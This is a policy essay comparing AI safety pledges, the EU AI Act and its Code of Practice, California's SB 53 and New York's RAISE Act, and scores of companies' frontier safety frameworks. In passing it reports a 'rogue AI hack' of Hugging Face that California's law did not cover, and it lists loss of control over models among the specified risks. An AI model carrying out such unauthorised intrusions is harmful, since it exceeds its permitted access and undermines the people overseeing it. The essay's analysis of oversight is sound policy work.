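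A test before release would not have prevented that summer's incidents, though, because the models involved were still in development. MacCarthy and Beier therefore wanted policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research itself.

### Whether pledges delay laws

Some critics think voluntary pledges do harm by taking pressure off legislators. A government that has announced an agreement can claim to have dealt with the problem, and opponents of regulation can ask for time to see how the agreement works. The political scientist Michael Givel made this charge against Responsible Care after studying confidential industry documents. He considered the programme a publicity effort to stave off regulation, according to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger.

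The timing of the Accord raises the same suspicion. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in mid-September 2026. It would have imposed a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. On 29 September, the day the companies signed the Accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Any senator can block a bill under that procedure, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, did so, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

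But Congress was already deadlocked when the companies signed the Accord. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported the breakdown hours earlier. Two weeks before that, Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would take no action on AI before the November election, and President Trump had dismissed the need for urgent federal rules. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. The Accord may have given opponents another reason to wait, but there is little evidence that it stopped a law that would otherwise have passed.

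Pledges can also be a step toward law, which was the White House's stated aim in 2023. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agreed that the commitments had to lead to binding regulation. Congress had not passed such a law by the time of the Accord, but California had, at least in part, with Senate Bill 53. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argued that other states had a moral duty to protect their citizens if Congress did not. The White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

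A pledge is more likely to lead to a law if it lists specific practices that legislators can copy and sets a date by which they will review it. If a bill is close to passing and wavering legislators accept a pledge instead, the pledge is more likely to delay legislation.

### When each side would be right

The critics' argument is strongest when a company gains a lot by releasing first and outsiders cannot see which safety work it has skipped. Both are largely true of advanced AI. Defenders would have a better case if the leading developers could inspect one another's safety work and large customers refused to buy from any developer that broke its promises. This should be easier than it was among the chemical industry's 1,500 companies because there are few leading AI developers.

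King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with INPO, which had fewer members and a federal regulator behind it. They tentatively concluded that self-regulation needs penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge each company. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King acknowledged that campaign groups or the threat of regulation could also discipline members. A threat can work before any law exists, but only if companies believe it, and it is harder to believe when the president opposes federal rules.

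A law, like a pledge, can fail because violations go undetected. If inspectors cannot see a developer's tests, they have almost no chance of catching it skimping on them, and even a $400 million fine will not make skimping unprofitable.

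## The case for codes backed by law

Some people want a law to set the duty and the penalty, and a code or the company's own framework to set out the method. They agree with defenders of voluntary codes that developers should choose their own tests and safeguards, because officials would often choose worse ones and take years to correct them. They also agree with critics that a company needs a reason to keep its promises once they become burdensome.

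### Persuasion first, penalties if it fails

The best-known theory behind this view comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres, an American law professor, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist. Scholars at the time disagreed about whether regulators should punish companies that broke the rules or persuade them to do better. Ayres and Braithwaite thought neither policy worked if a regulator applied it to every company. Cynical companies take advantage of a regulator that only persuades. A regulator that punishes every breach wastes money on companies that would have complied anyway, and makes their managers resentful and more likely to hide problems from inspectors.

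Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that a regulator start with persuasion. If the company keeps ignoring advice, it gets a warning letter, then a civil penalty, then a criminal prosecution, and may finally lose its licence. If it starts to cooperate, the regulator eases off. They drew these steps as a pyramid with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end.

Severe penalties exist largely to make the mild measures work. A manager who knows that the regulator can close the plant will take its phone calls seriously. But the regulator needs intermediate measures as well. If all it can do is close the plant, nobody will believe it would do so over a late report, and companies can safely ignore it on small matters.

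The Accord has only the base of the pyramid. A company that fails to hire an auditor by the deadline may face criticism, but the Accord doesn't empower any official to then issue a warning or a fine. By contrast, the nuclear industry's peer inspectors had the backing of a federal agency that could shut down reactors, as it did at Peach Bottom.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black point out in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that escalation is less suited to potentially catastrophic risks, because there may be no time to work through the steps. A warning letter is little use after a model has helped someone release a pathogen. Still, a regulator can start with tougher measures when the stakes are high. Much of what safety codes cover, such as testing, record-keeping and security, can also go wrong several times before anyone is hurt, which gives a regulator a chance to respond.

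### How the EU Code gets its legal force

In the European Union, the AI Act sets the duties. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law, among other things. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

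These duties are short and may leave a company unsure how much testing or security is enough. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice that give the detail. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission could impose its own common rules if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. This gave the industry a reason to help finish a code, because even companies that disliked the draft had to consider what officials might write without them. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later accepted the EU Code as adequate.

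Providers that don't sign the code have the same duties but must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that these providers compare their own measures with those in the code, and warned that they might receive more requests for information.

The Act also sets the penalties. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's official text, allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers that intentionally or negligently break the rules. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. In the invented example of two competing developers, neither could gain more than 40 million by skimping on safety work, so a fine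 of 300 million would outweigh the gain even if the chance of paying it were only one in seven.

The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, withholding or misstating information, refusing access to a model, or failing to take a measure the Commission requested, but not simply for breaking the code. When setting the amount, it must consider any commitments the provider made under a code. Article 101 does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine. A company would have a good case for a smaller fine if it followed the code carefully and still fell short, but not if it signed the code and then ignored it.

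The Act also has intermediate steps of the kind that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. Before requesting changes to a model, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with its provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers safeguards in these talks, the Commission can make the offer binding. The provider helps choose the safeguards but cannot then drop them when a competitor releases a better model.

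### Whether signing counts as proof

Lawyers have described the effect of signing in different ways. According to the legal publisher LexisNexis, following a code under the Act gives a company a "presumption of conformity". In EU product law, that term means authorities must treat a product as compliant unless they have evidence that it isn't. If LexisNexis were right, a signatory would start any dispute with an advantage.

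The text of the Act does not support this reading. Articles 53 and 55 allow providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. The presumption of conformity applies only to companies that comply with such a standard. Recital 117, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes the same distinction. The opening pages of the EU Code also warn that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

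Signing gives a company a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the Commission can still reject that argument. This matters for accountability because a presumption of compliance would shift much of the work of explaining from the company to the regulator. If the AI Office doubted a signatory's tests, it would need evidence against them before the company had to defend them. Without that presumption, the signatory must be ready to justify its tests.

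Signing still has practical benefits. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way would. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. However, a regulator that meets the same companies regularly may find it harder to be strict with them.

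### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. At least one small company, Accexible, had been on the list in April but was no longer there.

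Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted by Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*, the company supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "an over-reach". xAI must therefore prove in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

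Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, complained of "legal uncertainties for model developers" and of measures that went far beyond the Act. If Kaplan was right about the measures, Meta had a sensible reason not to sign, because a company can meet its duties under the Act without doing everything in the code. But a year later Meta signed the Accord, which calls for much less detail and is not backed by fines.

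No Chinese companies were among the first signatories, as TechInformed noted, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was on the September 2026 list. Nvidia, another signatory of the Accord, was also missing. Not signing does not exempt a company from the Act, which applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market.

### California and New York

American states have acted more directly by making it illegal for a developer to break its own safety framework. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

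Such a company chooses the standards and methods in its published framework (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). If it breaks the framework, only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

With each new model, the company must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also forbids a company to make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made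 them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed the range of incidents that companies must report, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also removed a requirement for outside audits. Most reportable incidents now have to involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that a mistake.

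New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one, which copied much of California's wording, in March 2026. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Wiley, explains that New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on reporting and publication. The amendments cut New York's penalties by 90%. The original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

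| | EU AI Act with the EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| **Company breaks its own framework** | Punishable only if it also infringes the Act | Punishable | Punishable |
| **Maximum fine** | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
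| **Who can seek or impose it** | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |

The American fines are very small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that California's main duties cover. In the invented example, the attorney general would have to prove 40 violations to cancel out a $40 million gain from skimping. A lawsuit could still hurt a company by bringing internal documents into court and giving customers and investors an official finding that the company broke its commitments.

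But the attorney general must first learn of the breach. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but the late amendments removed contractors from that protection.

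Both states also face federal opposition. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. State laws can still influence companies well beyond the state. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to comply everywhere with the strictest common standard. Illinois has now passed its own law, which requires outside assessment, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has joined a state senator in proposing a bill to slow AI development (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026)).

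### The incentive to promise little

The most serious objection to the American approach is that companies face more legal risk for making specific promises than for making vague ones. Suppose one company's framework commits it to testing each model with 100 novices, and to withholding any model that helps more than ten of them complete a dangerous laboratory task. Another company commits only to "appropriate testing" and "proportionate safeguards". If both release a model after testing it with 20 novices, the first company has broken its framework and could face a fine, while the second has probably done nothing illegal. The first company therefore has a legal reason to remove the numbers from its framework.

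Braithwaite considered this problem long before AI safety frameworks existed. He and Ayres favoured enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules and the state punishes it for breaking them. Braithwaite acknowledged that companies would try to write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law, so he proposed that the regulator review the rules first and send back any that were too weak. California punishes companies for breaking their own rules but does not require a regulator to approve those rules first.

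Supporters of SB 53 can reply that the law prescribes minimum content. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics that a framework must address. They include the company's thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased models and its response to incidents. A company that publishes nothing about thresholds has therefore broken the law, even if it has made few promises.

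This stops a company from leaving out a topic but does little to prevent vague answers. The law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic. A company could write that it consults outside assessors where it considers this useful, and it would be hard to show later that it had broken that commitment. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment.

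A company can also avoid breaking an inconvenient promise by changing it first. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, along with a justification, but no official has to accept the justification. Companies need some freedom to make changes because tests go out of date, and the published justification gives critics something to quote. Still, the law holds a company only to its current framework, which may be weaker than the one it published when it wanted to reassure the public.

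Rules on what a framework must contain would work better if they set some minimum standards. A law could require every threshold to name the test that triggers it and every safeguard to have a deadline, without choosing the test or the safeguard. Outsiders could then check whether a company did what it promised, and a framework that promised only "appropriate testing" would not be valid. New York's new office could move toward this by using its power to make companies publish more. The law's supporters have not settled how far to go. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make.

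The European approach is less vulnerable to this problem because a company's duties do not depend on what it promises. A signatory that writes a vague framework still has to assess and reduce systemic risks under Article 55, and the framework will be poor evidence that it has done so. But Article 55 is itself vague. When the Commission and a company disagree about whether the company has reduced a risk enough, the Commission has to decide what "enough" means and may have to defend its answer in court. Deciding this takes more expertise than checking whether a company followed its framework.

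Companies may also have reasons to be specific that outweigh the risk of a fine. A large customer may want to see actual tests, and a maximum penalty of $1 million gives a company little reason to upset that customer by deleting the tests. But if legislators raise the penalties without tightening the rules on content, the incentive to be vague could grow. Legislators therefore need to raise fines and minimum content requirements together.

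### What happened to the disinformation code

The EU has already made one voluntary code part of a legal regime. In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation, which committed them to measures such as closing fake accounts and making political advertising more transparent. Breaking the code carried no penalty, and the companies largely reported on themselves. The Commission reviewed the code in 2020 and found that companies applied it unevenly and that it lacked common indicators for measuring whether it worked.

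A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Companies could still choose which commitments to accept, but by then the EU had agreed on the Digital Services Act, a law that requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. In early 2023 the Commission criticised Twitter's first report under the new code for containing too little data, and in May Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, withdrew. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, warned that the company could not escape regulation by leaving.

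Breton was partly right. Twitter, soon renamed X, had to comply with the Digital Services Act from August 2023 even though it had left the code. The Commission opened formal proceedings against it that December and fined it €120 million two years later. The fine was for a misleading system of verified accounts, an inadequate register of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. But the decision did not settle whether X had done enough about disinformation, the subject of the code. Enforcement was slow and began with the breaches that were easiest to prove.

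In July 2025 the disinformation code became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. It remains voluntary, but the Commission can use it as a benchmark when judging whether a platform has met its duties. Some companies responded by promising less. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos, and would drop the code's fact-checking commitments before the change took effect. Similarly, xAI signed only one chapter of the EU Code. These decisions suggest that companies consider commitments more carefully once a regulator can use them against the company.

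The change also expanded the yearly independent audits that the Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms, so auditors must now check whether those that stay in the code have kept their commitments. The AI Act does not require comparable audits of developers of general-purpose models, so the AI Office has to rely on its own inquiries and on whatever outside assessment the EU Code requires.

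## How much the EU Code leaves to companies

Article 55 of the AI Act leaves open how much systemic risk is too much, so much depends on the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code. Independent experts wrote the official text, which the European Commission publishes. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments. Most require a signatory to answer a particular question about its model and explain the answer to the AI Office, but the company decides what the answer is.

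### Writing the framework

Under Commitment 1, each company writes its own safety framework. The framework must include the company's risk tiers and its reasons for choosing them, the safeguards it would need at each tier, and the points in a model's life at which it will run extra tests. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

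The Code also requires companies to describe whether governments or other outsiders influence their decisions to go ahead with a model. A company could comply by writing that outsiders have no influence.

Earlier drafts of the Code gave more detail on what a framework should contain. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the drafters had reduced this detail and relied more on general principles. It thought the Commission might be hoping that companies would reach their own consensus.

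A company cannot leave out the most widely discussed dangers, however. Every signatory with a model that the chapter covers must examine four specified risks:

- **Weapons:** the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or contributes to an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks possible.
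- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and decide which of them its model poses. It then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The tests must be at least state of the art, and some must be open-ended, since these might reveal something unexpected. The estimate can be a range of probabilities or a single word such as "moderate".

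### Setting the limits

Measure 4.1 covers the most important choice, where to set the limits. For the four specified risks, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. A company whose model reaches the top tier therefore has to define another above it. For other risks, the company can use a different kind of limit if tiers are unsuitable.

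The company then describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and why this method works. The chapter's long glossary has no entry for "acceptable".

When the company compares a model with the risk limits it has set, it must add a safety margin. Suppose it measures biological risk by how much of a laboratory-planning exercise novices can complete with the model's help, and requires stronger safeguards before releasing any model that reaches 60 per cent. In the test, novices complete 52 per cent. The margin has to allow for the possibility that testers missed some of the model's abilities, that later improvements may make it more capable, and that users may find ways round its safeguards. If the company adds five points, the result is 57 and it can release the model, but if it adds ten, the result is 62 and it must first strengthen the safeguards.

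The chapter lists the uncertainties the margin must account for but does not set its size, so the company chooses both the threshold of 60 and the margin of five. But once it has written them into its framework, it cannot release a model that scores 58 without adding safeguards, breaking the framework or changing it. If it changes the framework, it must record how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

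### Deciding whether to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, a company may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must act before proceeding, for example by holding the model back, limiting who can use it or withdrawing it from the market. It must also add safeguards and then repeat the assessment.

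But the company itself determines whether the risk is acceptable, and no official has to agree before the model goes on sale.

The company does have to defend its decision in a Model Report, which Commitment 7 requires it to give the AI Office. The report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins, and describe how the company decided to proceed. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If a company writes that its safeguards are adequate as long as nobody can get round them easily, and a researcher then publishes an easy way to do so, the company has to update the report.

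The AI Office also gets the results of every evaluation relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It can ask for more. Someone who reads the samples can often tell whether a model scored low because it lacks an ability, because it refused to answer, or because a software fault cut the test short.

Companies can redact a Model Report only where national security law requires it. They must keep records of their key decisions, and of their reasons for relying on a particular method as best practice or state of the art, in case the AI Office asks. The office made its first formal requests for information from developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

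This is much closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than a report to the public or to a company's own board, but the standard the AI Office would apply is still unclear.

### What "appropriate" means

Much of that standard depends on the word "appropriate", which the chapter applies to tiers, margins and safeguards, among other things. The glossary limits it to what is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whereas its ordinary meaning would give a company almost unlimited discretion. A test that cannot detect the danger is therefore not appropriate, even if it saves the company money.

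Two other definitions set a rough scale of quality. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best at the time, and "state of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. According to the chapter's introductory recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

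Best practice depends on what developers accept, so the standard could stay low if they all used the same weak test. Developers have less control over the state of the art, since a university or a government institute can advance it by publishing a better method. But researchers often disagree about which method is better, and a company can choose the view that suits it.

The Code is much more precise where engineers already have settled methods. A company chooses which attackers its security should withstand, but these attackers must include outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The chapter also lists protections, such as 256-bit encryption for stored models. A company can replace a listed protection only with one that achieves the same objective.

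However, the whole security commitment lapses if anyone can download a more capable model, so one company's duty depends on what other companies release. The drafters presumably saw little point in guarding a model when thieves could simply download a better one.

The table below sets out who makes each decision and what limits or checks it.

| Decision | Who decides | Limit or check |
|---|---|---|
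| Which risks to examine | The company, apart from the four specified risks | Explains in the Model Report how it identified them |
| How to test the model | The company | Tests must be at least state of the art; AI Office gets results and samples |
| Where to set risk tiers | The company | Tiers must be measurable, with one above the model's level; written reasons |
| How large a safety margin to use | The company | Must reflect the listed uncertainties; details in the Model Report |
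| Which safeguards are enough | The company | Must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them; company describes their limitations |
| Which attackers to guard against | The company, above a defined minimum | Explains how its security meets the goal |
| Whether the risk is acceptable | The company | Detailed justification to the AI Office |
| Whether to proceed | The company, but only if it finds the risk acceptable | Describes how it reached the decision |
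| Whether a model is similarly safe or safer | The company | Benchmark scores and written reasons |
| When to change the framework | The company, which must also review it regularly | Changelog and unredacted copy to the AI Office |

The company makes every decision in the table, and the AI Office usually sees the reasons only once the company has made it.

### When a new model counts as similarly safe

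Developers often release new versions of a model that differ only slightly from the last. Full outside testing of each version would be expensive and would occupy evaluators who could be examining more dangerous models. Appendix 2 therefore excuses a company from some duties if a new model is a "similarly safe or safer model" compared with an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The company applies this test to each risk separately.

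The new model must meet three conditions. First, the company must not foresee a materially different way for the risk to arise. Second, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Third, the company must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk, and have no other reason to believe the risk has materially increased. The Code makes an exception for "minor increases in capabilities" that cause no material increase in risk.

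Suppose a company has accepted a model's biological risk and sent the AI Office its Model Report. It now wants to release a successor and runs both models on three hypothetical benchmarks of biological knowledge.

| Benchmark | Accepted model | Successor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 61 | −1 |
| B | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| C | 55 | 58 | +3 |

The successor would pass on benchmarks A and B. It scores three points higher on C, so the company can treat it as similarly safe only if it can explain why the increase doesn't matter.

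The company might argue that the rise is due to chance. If C has 500 questions and the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.55 × 0.45/500 + 0.58 × 0.42/500), or about 3.1 percentage points, so a three-point gain could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 questions, the standard error would be only 0.7 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the company should not benefit from choosing a small, noisy benchmark. The appendix allows only a *negligible* margin of error and requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors.

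The company's better argument is that the rise is minor. On a 500-question benchmark, three points means the successor answered 15 more questions correctly. The company can reasonably say that the model is no more useful to someone making a weapon if those questions are scattered across general biology, but the rise might represent a serious increase in risk if most of them concern a step at which novices usually fail. The company sees the questions first and decides which description fits.

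If the company calls the rise minor, and the other conditions hold, it need not have outside evaluators test the successor for biological risk before release or give them access to do so afterwards. If the successor also meets the conditions for every other risk, the company need not publish a summary of the Model Report or send the AI Office routine updates to the report. If the company decides the rise is not minor, all these duties apply.

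The company still has to send the AI Office a Model Report in either case, and must justify in it any claim that a model is similarly safe. The AI Office could ask for the 15 questions and disagree. Outsiders would have much less chance to object, because a company that judges its model safe is also freed from the duties that would let them check.

Another problem is that a company can choose a reference model that never went through the chapter's assessment, if the model was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 and the company has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

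Small increases could also add up. Four successors, each three points better than the last, would take the score on benchmark C from 55 to 67. Newer reference models must have completed the full assessment, but the appendix does not make clear whether a model that skipped some parts as "similarly safe" counts as having completed it. If it does, each successor could become the reference for the next, and none of the four would need outside testing. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring companies to compare every new model with the last one that outside evaluators tested.

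### How much companies promise in their own frameworks

The EU Code gives companies a lot of discretion, but they could still choose to make strict commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) examined how much twelve companies had promised in their published frameworks. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, which Campos founded.

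They scored each framework on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. A framework got 0 per cent on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100 per cent if it met the highest standard, with five steps in between. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others reviewed them all.

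The scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all its peers' best provisions would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Highest company score | Peer ceiling |
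|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The companies' main defence is that the science is too young for firm commitments. The low ceiling for risk analysis supports this. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to set a good numerical limit for some dangers. The defence is weaker for governance, where the ceiling was higher. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and audit departments for decades, and some AI companies had already promised similar arrangements. The others could have adopted them without any scientific advance.

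The frameworks were often vaguest about the most important decisions. In many, companies promised only to consider a pause "as appropriate", and senior executives usually made the final decision. Companies tended to set thresholds at "meaningful" help to an attacker without defining the word. None set a clear numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of attacks they must stop.

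A few companies were more specific. xAI defined the harm it wanted to avoid as more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI set one threshold at a model that would let it make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. These examples suggest that companies can write measurable tiers for at least some risks, as the EU Code now requires.

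Several companies also measured their risks against those of their competitors. Anthropic's framework at the time allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival had released an equally dangerous model without them, reasoning that its own model would then add little risk. Anthropic promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. This reasoning might be sound for each company individually, but if they all followed it, one careless release could lower the standard for everyone. The EU Code has no clear rule against this argument, and its own security exemption follows similar logic.

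Stelling and colleagues could track changes at two companies. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research. A later version referred only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several statements about its own actions. Neither company clearly justified the changes.

The EU Code's changelog is meant to prevent silent changes like these, but it may not prevent a company from weakening its promises and explaining why. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic published extensive reasons for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. Under the EU Code, the AI Office would also have to ask whether the revised framework was still state of the art.

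The study measured what companies promised in writing, not what they did, so a careless company with a well-written framework could score higher than a cautious one with a short framework. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind, for example, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores so that readers could check them.

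The scores are also based only on public documents, and companies may give the AI Office more detail than they publish. Anthropic's score came from its May 2025 policy, although the company published a separate compliance framework that December.

Stelling and colleagues concluded that current frameworks were better suited to experimentation than to accountability. A company still learning to manage risks can use a flexible document to record its current approach and revise it. A regulator, however, needs to know in advance what the company will do in order to check later whether the company did it. The researchers did not say which purpose should come first, but the EU and California now rely on frameworks for accountability, and an inspector can check little against the words "as appropriate".

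### How guidance can narrow the choice

The AI Office can make the EU Code more specific without renegotiating it. The chapter's recitals require companies to interpret it in line with any guidance the office issues on the AI Act, so official explanations of a vague clause can make some excuses harder to use.

One attempt to clarify the chapter is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This October report is about Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. The measure divides the work into four responsibilities:

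- **Oversight:** supervising how the company manages risk.
- **Ownership:** managing the risks from day to day and responding to incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping the people who manage the risks and checking on their work.
- **Assurance:** giving the board, or another independent body, evidence about whether the arrangements are adequate.

Companies can divide these responsibilities to suit their structure, but the measure also describes an arrangement that is presumed to be enough. Under this arrangement, a large company has a board committee that oversees risk, and executives in charge of research or products are responsible for the risks they create. A different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors them. Someone else provides assurance with the help of internal auditors.

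If a company makes its head of research responsible for both building models and monitoring their risks, it loses the benefit of the presumption but can still argue that the arrangement suits a company of its kind. Clearer guidance could weaken that argument by explaining why the two jobs should be separate and when, if ever, one person may do both.

The report uses the ordinary methods of legal interpretation, considering the usual meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each measure. It also applies general principles of EU law, including *effet utile*, which requires a legal text to be read so that it has a practical effect. It then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

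A checklist breaks the question "Have you allocated responsibility appropriately?" into questions with shorter answers, such as who monitors the risks and whether that person also runs a product team. In the frameworks study, only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and the median score on that criterion was zero.

The report's recommendations do not change the EU Code, so a company could still defend another arrangement. But it would have to explain why it had departed from advice the Commission had published.

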